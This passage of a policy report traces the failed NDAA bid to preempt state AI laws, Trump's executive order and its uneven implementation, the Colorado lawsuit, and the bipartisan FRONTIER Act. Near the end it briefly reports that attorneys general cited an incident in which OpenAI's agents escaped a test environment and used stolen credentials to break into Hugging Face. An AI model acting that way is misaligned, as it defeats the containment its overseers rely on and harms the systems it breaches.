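Within a week of Scalise's first remark, two senior members of the committees writing the defense bill had publicly opposed the provision. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a giveaway to Big Tech at the expense of states' rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected on procedural grounds, saying that negotiators traditionally add outside measures "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it" and that he understood they did not agree on this one.

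The "four corners" are the chairman and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. If the committees that handled the summer moratorium were responsible here too, the four were Guthrie and Pallone in the House and Cruz and Cantwell in the Senate. Pallone had just spoken against preemption, and Cantwell had led the fight against it in June. Under the custom Rogers described, either of them could have kept the provision out. A measure to repeal sanctions on Syria, which had also been in trouble, moved forward that same week when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, dropped his objections.

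The White House kept pushing for the provision through Thanksgiving. On 1 December Everett reported that some Republicans and most Democrats opposed it, and that congressional leaders would not let it block the defense bill.

Thune sounded doubtful the next day. "That's controversial, as you know," he said in remarks published in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. "Both sides are kind of dug in." He thought the White House was still working with members of both chambers on "something that works but preserves states' rights". Rogers planned to release the whole defense bill two days later. By then he too had said that the provision had "lost its momentum" and lacked support, according to Adams.

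Scalise conceded the same day, telling reporters that preemption was something "you have to build a separate coalition on" and that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit", PYMNTS reported. He said Republicans were looking at other places for it.

Some opponents kept sending letters. On 3 December the Office of Rep. Clarke (2025) published one in which 44 House members asked the Armed Services leaders to keep preemption out of the final bill.

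The House Armed Services Committee released the final text without the provision on the night of 7 December, according to MeriTalk. The House approved it by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December, and the Senate by 77 to 20 on 17 December (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2026). Trump signed it on 18 December, a week after his executive order on state AI laws.

### Why it failed

Republican leaders said little in public about their reasons. In their remarks, Rogers, Thune and Scalise did not mention the 60-vote threshold or name the members who had refused. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited the "widespread and powerful coalition" of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and others that had opposed the measure, but his group belonged to that coalition and had an interest in crediting it. Any fuller explanation is an inference from the vote counts and the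 sequence of events.

The 60-vote threshold probably mattered most. In June a simple majority would have been enough, but Cruz could not keep one. Reaching 60 in December would have required a very different measure, or Democrats too worried about opposing a defense bill to carry out their threat. Republican leaders could have kept the provision in and dared Democrats to vote no, but they would have risked losing a bill with broad support. Without the provision, it cleared the Senate's vote to end debate by 76 to 20, according to The Lobby's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

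Even a united Republican party would have been seven votes short, so the split among Republicans cannot explain the failure by itself. The split did raise the number of Democrats that supporters needed, and it made it harder to blame Democrats alone for holding up the defense bill. The number of votes required had clearly changed since the summer, but there is little sign that the split had widened. Seventeen Republican governors had already opposed the moratorium in June. In the autumn, DeSantis was outspoken, but Sanders's office was careful not to criticize Trump.

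Rogers's resistance is the best documented of the possible causes, since he stated it openly and early. The committees' leaders also had unusual control over the text because they negotiated it directly, without a formal conference. They left out other disputed measures too, an expansion of fertility coverage and a housing package, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*. Rogers objected to the lack of agreement, not to preemption. By his own account, he would have had no procedural complaint if Pallone and Cantwell had accepted the provision. The custom he defended gave Democrats a way to stop the provision before any vote, which may be why nobody tested Schatz's threat.

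The lack of an agreed text hurt supporters too. They had 17 days between Scalise's first remark and the bill's planned release, and Thune's comments suggest they were still looking for wording two days before that release. More time might have helped, but the disagreement was about substance as well as wording. Stronger federal rules or more carve-outs could have attracted Democrats, but each concession would have made preemption less valuable to the companies asking for it.

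The White House also had an alternative that needed no votes in Congress. A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked in November, and Everett reported that Trump might act on his own if the provision failed. Having this option may have made the White House less willing to compromise, though nobody involved has said so.

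## Trump's executive order and the attempts that followed

The draft executive order leaked on 19 November 2025, the day after Trump told Congress to put preemption in the defense bill. It contained most of what he signed three weeks later, including a Justice Department team to sue states and a threat to their broadband funding. Reuters reported on 21 November that the White House had put the draft on hold, which left Congress time to try the NDAA. The letter that Doris Matsui's office published on 26 November still objected to both the proposed order and the NDAA provision.

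The morning after negotiators released the final defense bill without preemption, Trump wrote on Truth Social that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and promised an order that week. He signed it on 11 December, with Cruz, Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, beside him. The draft had criticized California's SB 53, but the signed version named only Colorado's AI act and included a promise to spare some kinds of state law.

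### What Trump told the agencies to do

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump repeated the complaints about a patchwork of state laws and "ideological bias" in models, and added that some states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". He wrote that until Congress passed a national standard, his administration had to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

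Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. Trump suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but left the attorney general free to use any other legal ground.

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump otherwise defined "onerous" only by reference to his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, so the department had wide discretion.

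Section 5 required Commerce to issue a notice, also by 11 March, making states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

The order also directed two independent regulators to act. Section 6 gave the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

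Finally, under section 8, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were to recommend a preemption law to Congress. They could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or a state government's purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the order did not bar the task force from suing over a child safety law. The White House said, however, that it would not target laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), carried by ABC News.

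### Why an order could not replace the NDAA provision

An act of Congress can override state law directly, but an executive order only instructs federal agencies. After Trump signed the order, companies still had to obey state AI laws unless a court, a valid federal rule or Congress displaced them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that week that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

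The threat to broadband money is open to challenge because the Constitution gives Congress the power to set the terms of federal spending. The Supreme Court has required grant conditions to be clear to the states when they accept the money and to relate to the program's purpose. Congress created BEAD to build broadband networks and set no condition about AI. Cruz, by contrast, had asked Congress to write his condition into the statute. Trump tried to connect state AI laws to BEAD's purpose by telling Commerce to describe how differing laws threaten "BEAD-funded deployments" and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. That connection is weak, since a state's rules for chatbots do not make it harder to lay cable. The order cites the grant section of the BEAD statute as its authority and limits the penalty to what federal law allows, leaving the courts to decide what that is.

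Federal agencies can preempt state law only under powers Congress has given them. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and Congress has never authorized it to regulate AI models. The FTC has power over deceptive practices, including those of AI companies, but the FTC Act has no clause expressly overriding state law. The task force would also have had trouble arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, because few federal AI regulations existed for state laws to conflict with.

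Arguments about interstate commerce rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits the burdens states can place on trade and which Andreessen Horowitz had also invoked. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers had raised them. It held that effects in other states do not by themselves make a law unconstitutional. The administration could still argue that a particular AI law burdens national commerce far more than it helps the state, but it would need evidence of that law's costs, and the industry estimates of 2025 provided little.

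### What the agencies carried out

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January, one day before the deadline. The Commerce Department missed its deadline to release a list of onerous laws. After the Justice Department joined a case against Colorado in late April, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that Commerce still had not released the list.

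The missing list held up other parts of the order. The list was supposed to determine which states would lose non-deployment funds, and the FCC's 90-day period would begin only when Commerce published it. In mid-June the Associated Press wrote that the White House had given no indication of withholding money from any state.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on a draft, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They reasoned that users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they have asked for or would reasonably assume. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) identified this expectation as central to the policy. By the commissioners' reasoning, a company that secretly steers its system's answers toward another goal may be deceiving users, even if it does so to comply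 with state law. A state law that requires such steering would then conflict with the FTC Act, which would override it to the extent of the conflict.

But the commissioners also wrote that a company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully disclosing what its model is designed to do. If a company can satisfy both governments by adding an honest notice, the state and federal laws do not seem to conflict, and without a conflict the theory gives no reason to set the state law aside. The law firm Steptoe listed the effect of such disclosures among the questions the draft left unresolved.

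Critics also disputed the premise. EPIC (2026) argued that a company does not deceive consumers by obeying a law passed to protect them. EFF (2026) objected on free-speech grounds, because the policy would have a federal agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Both groups said the FTC lacked the power to preempt state AI laws. In any case, a policy statement does not bind courts, since it only announces how an agency intends to apply the law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described this one as proposed.

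### The case over Colorado's law

The administration's first court action against a state AI law began with a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over the state's AI act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026), xAI claimed that the act's rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The company cited the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, and the rights to due process and equal protection.

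On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case challenging a state's AI rules. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Trump had listed interstate commerce first among the task force's possible arguments, but Jenner & Block pointed out that the department's complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states. The department's press release did not mention the task force.

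The department's equal protection argument attacked the diversity exemption in Colorado's act. Winning on that ground would have done little to help it challenge California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, or most state laws on deepfakes and chatbots.

No court ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) approved an agreement that suspended the case and enforcement of the act. Under the agreement, xAI would ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules or a replacement law. Colorado would not enforce the act over anything companies did up to 14 days after the judge ruled on that request.

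Colorado legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Polis signed it two weeks later. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This retreat began before the lawsuit, which probably sped it up. On 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, a state working group proposed a narrower law based on transparency and notice, according to the law firm Proskauer. Polis had also supported a federal moratorium in 2025. The rewrite did not end the dispute with Washington. The FTC's July draft used Colorado's revised act as its example.

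Elsewhere, federal pressure had mixed results. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed SB 315, which requires developers of large models to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto, Broadband Breakfast reported.

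Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Many of these bills were narrower than earlier proposals, and fewer tried to hold developers responsible for bias. Governors had already vetoed or derailed several of the broader earlier proposals, so the order was not the only reason for caution.

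### Preemption returns to Congress

Scalise had said in December that Republicans were looking at other places for preemption. He later reportedly planned with Johnson, Sacks and Kratsios to pair preemption with bills on children's online safety. That would have addressed the Republican objection about child safety, but not the one about states' rights.

Blackburn, whose change of mind had ended the compromise of June 2025, now proposed preemption herself. On 18 March 2026 she released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would write Trump's order into law and add protections for children, artists and others. Including these protections was consistent with her demand in 2025 that Congress pass its own before preempting state laws. In her office's statement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she praised Trump for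 seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that she had been working on the draft with the White House.

The White House published its legislative recommendation two days later. It asked Congress to override conflicting state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could lead to lawsuits.

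The first detailed bipartisan proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, came on 4 June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had challenged Republicans in November 2025 to discuss their preemption plans in public. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the summer moratorium, it included federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification of the most advanced models.

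Opponents thought the ban on state laws covered far more than the federal rules would replace. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the federal rules did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State leaders feared losing the power to respond to AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would require a deal between the parties even with the president and the courts involved.

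### From a three-year ban to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. On 23 July they introduced its rules for advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the requirements increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
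| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also hire a federally licensed organization to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

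The bill defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The commerce secretary could temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind. Breaking the reporting and audit rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce those rules alongside the federal government. The bill addressed Pallone's 2025 complaint about congressional inaction by creating substantive national duties.

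The bill's preemption was also much narrower than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people that use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (the safety law written by Alex Bores) and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The summary does not mention the three-year limit.

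The word "new" could cause confusion because it might protect duties that states had already imposed, yet the sponsors' examples included SB 53, which California had enacted in 2025. Colorado's law would probably survive either way because it concerns decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, even though it was the only one Trump had singled out in his order.

The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even modest transparency rules. The group endorsed the July bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office. Obernolte emphasized the benefits for companies, telling Ripon Advance that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*,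 2026).

State officials continued to ask for both federal rules and powers of their own. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI immediately while preserving states' ability to oversee the industry. Their letter, described in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face.

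In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace the bar on state obligations with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal act. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

This is close to the federal floor that Bonta requested in 2025, and it would do little for Scalise or the companies that supported the NDAA provision. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July version. Under a floor, someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. That is simple when two laws set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, but much harder when one requires stricter audits and the other fuller public reports.

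No preemption bill had become law by the end of November. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democratic leaders will control which bills reach the floor. Pallone and Cantwell, who opposed preemption in 2025, will be in line to lead the committees responsible for AI if they remain the senior Democrats on them. A contested bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Trump's order calls for a national standard that forbids conflicting state laws.
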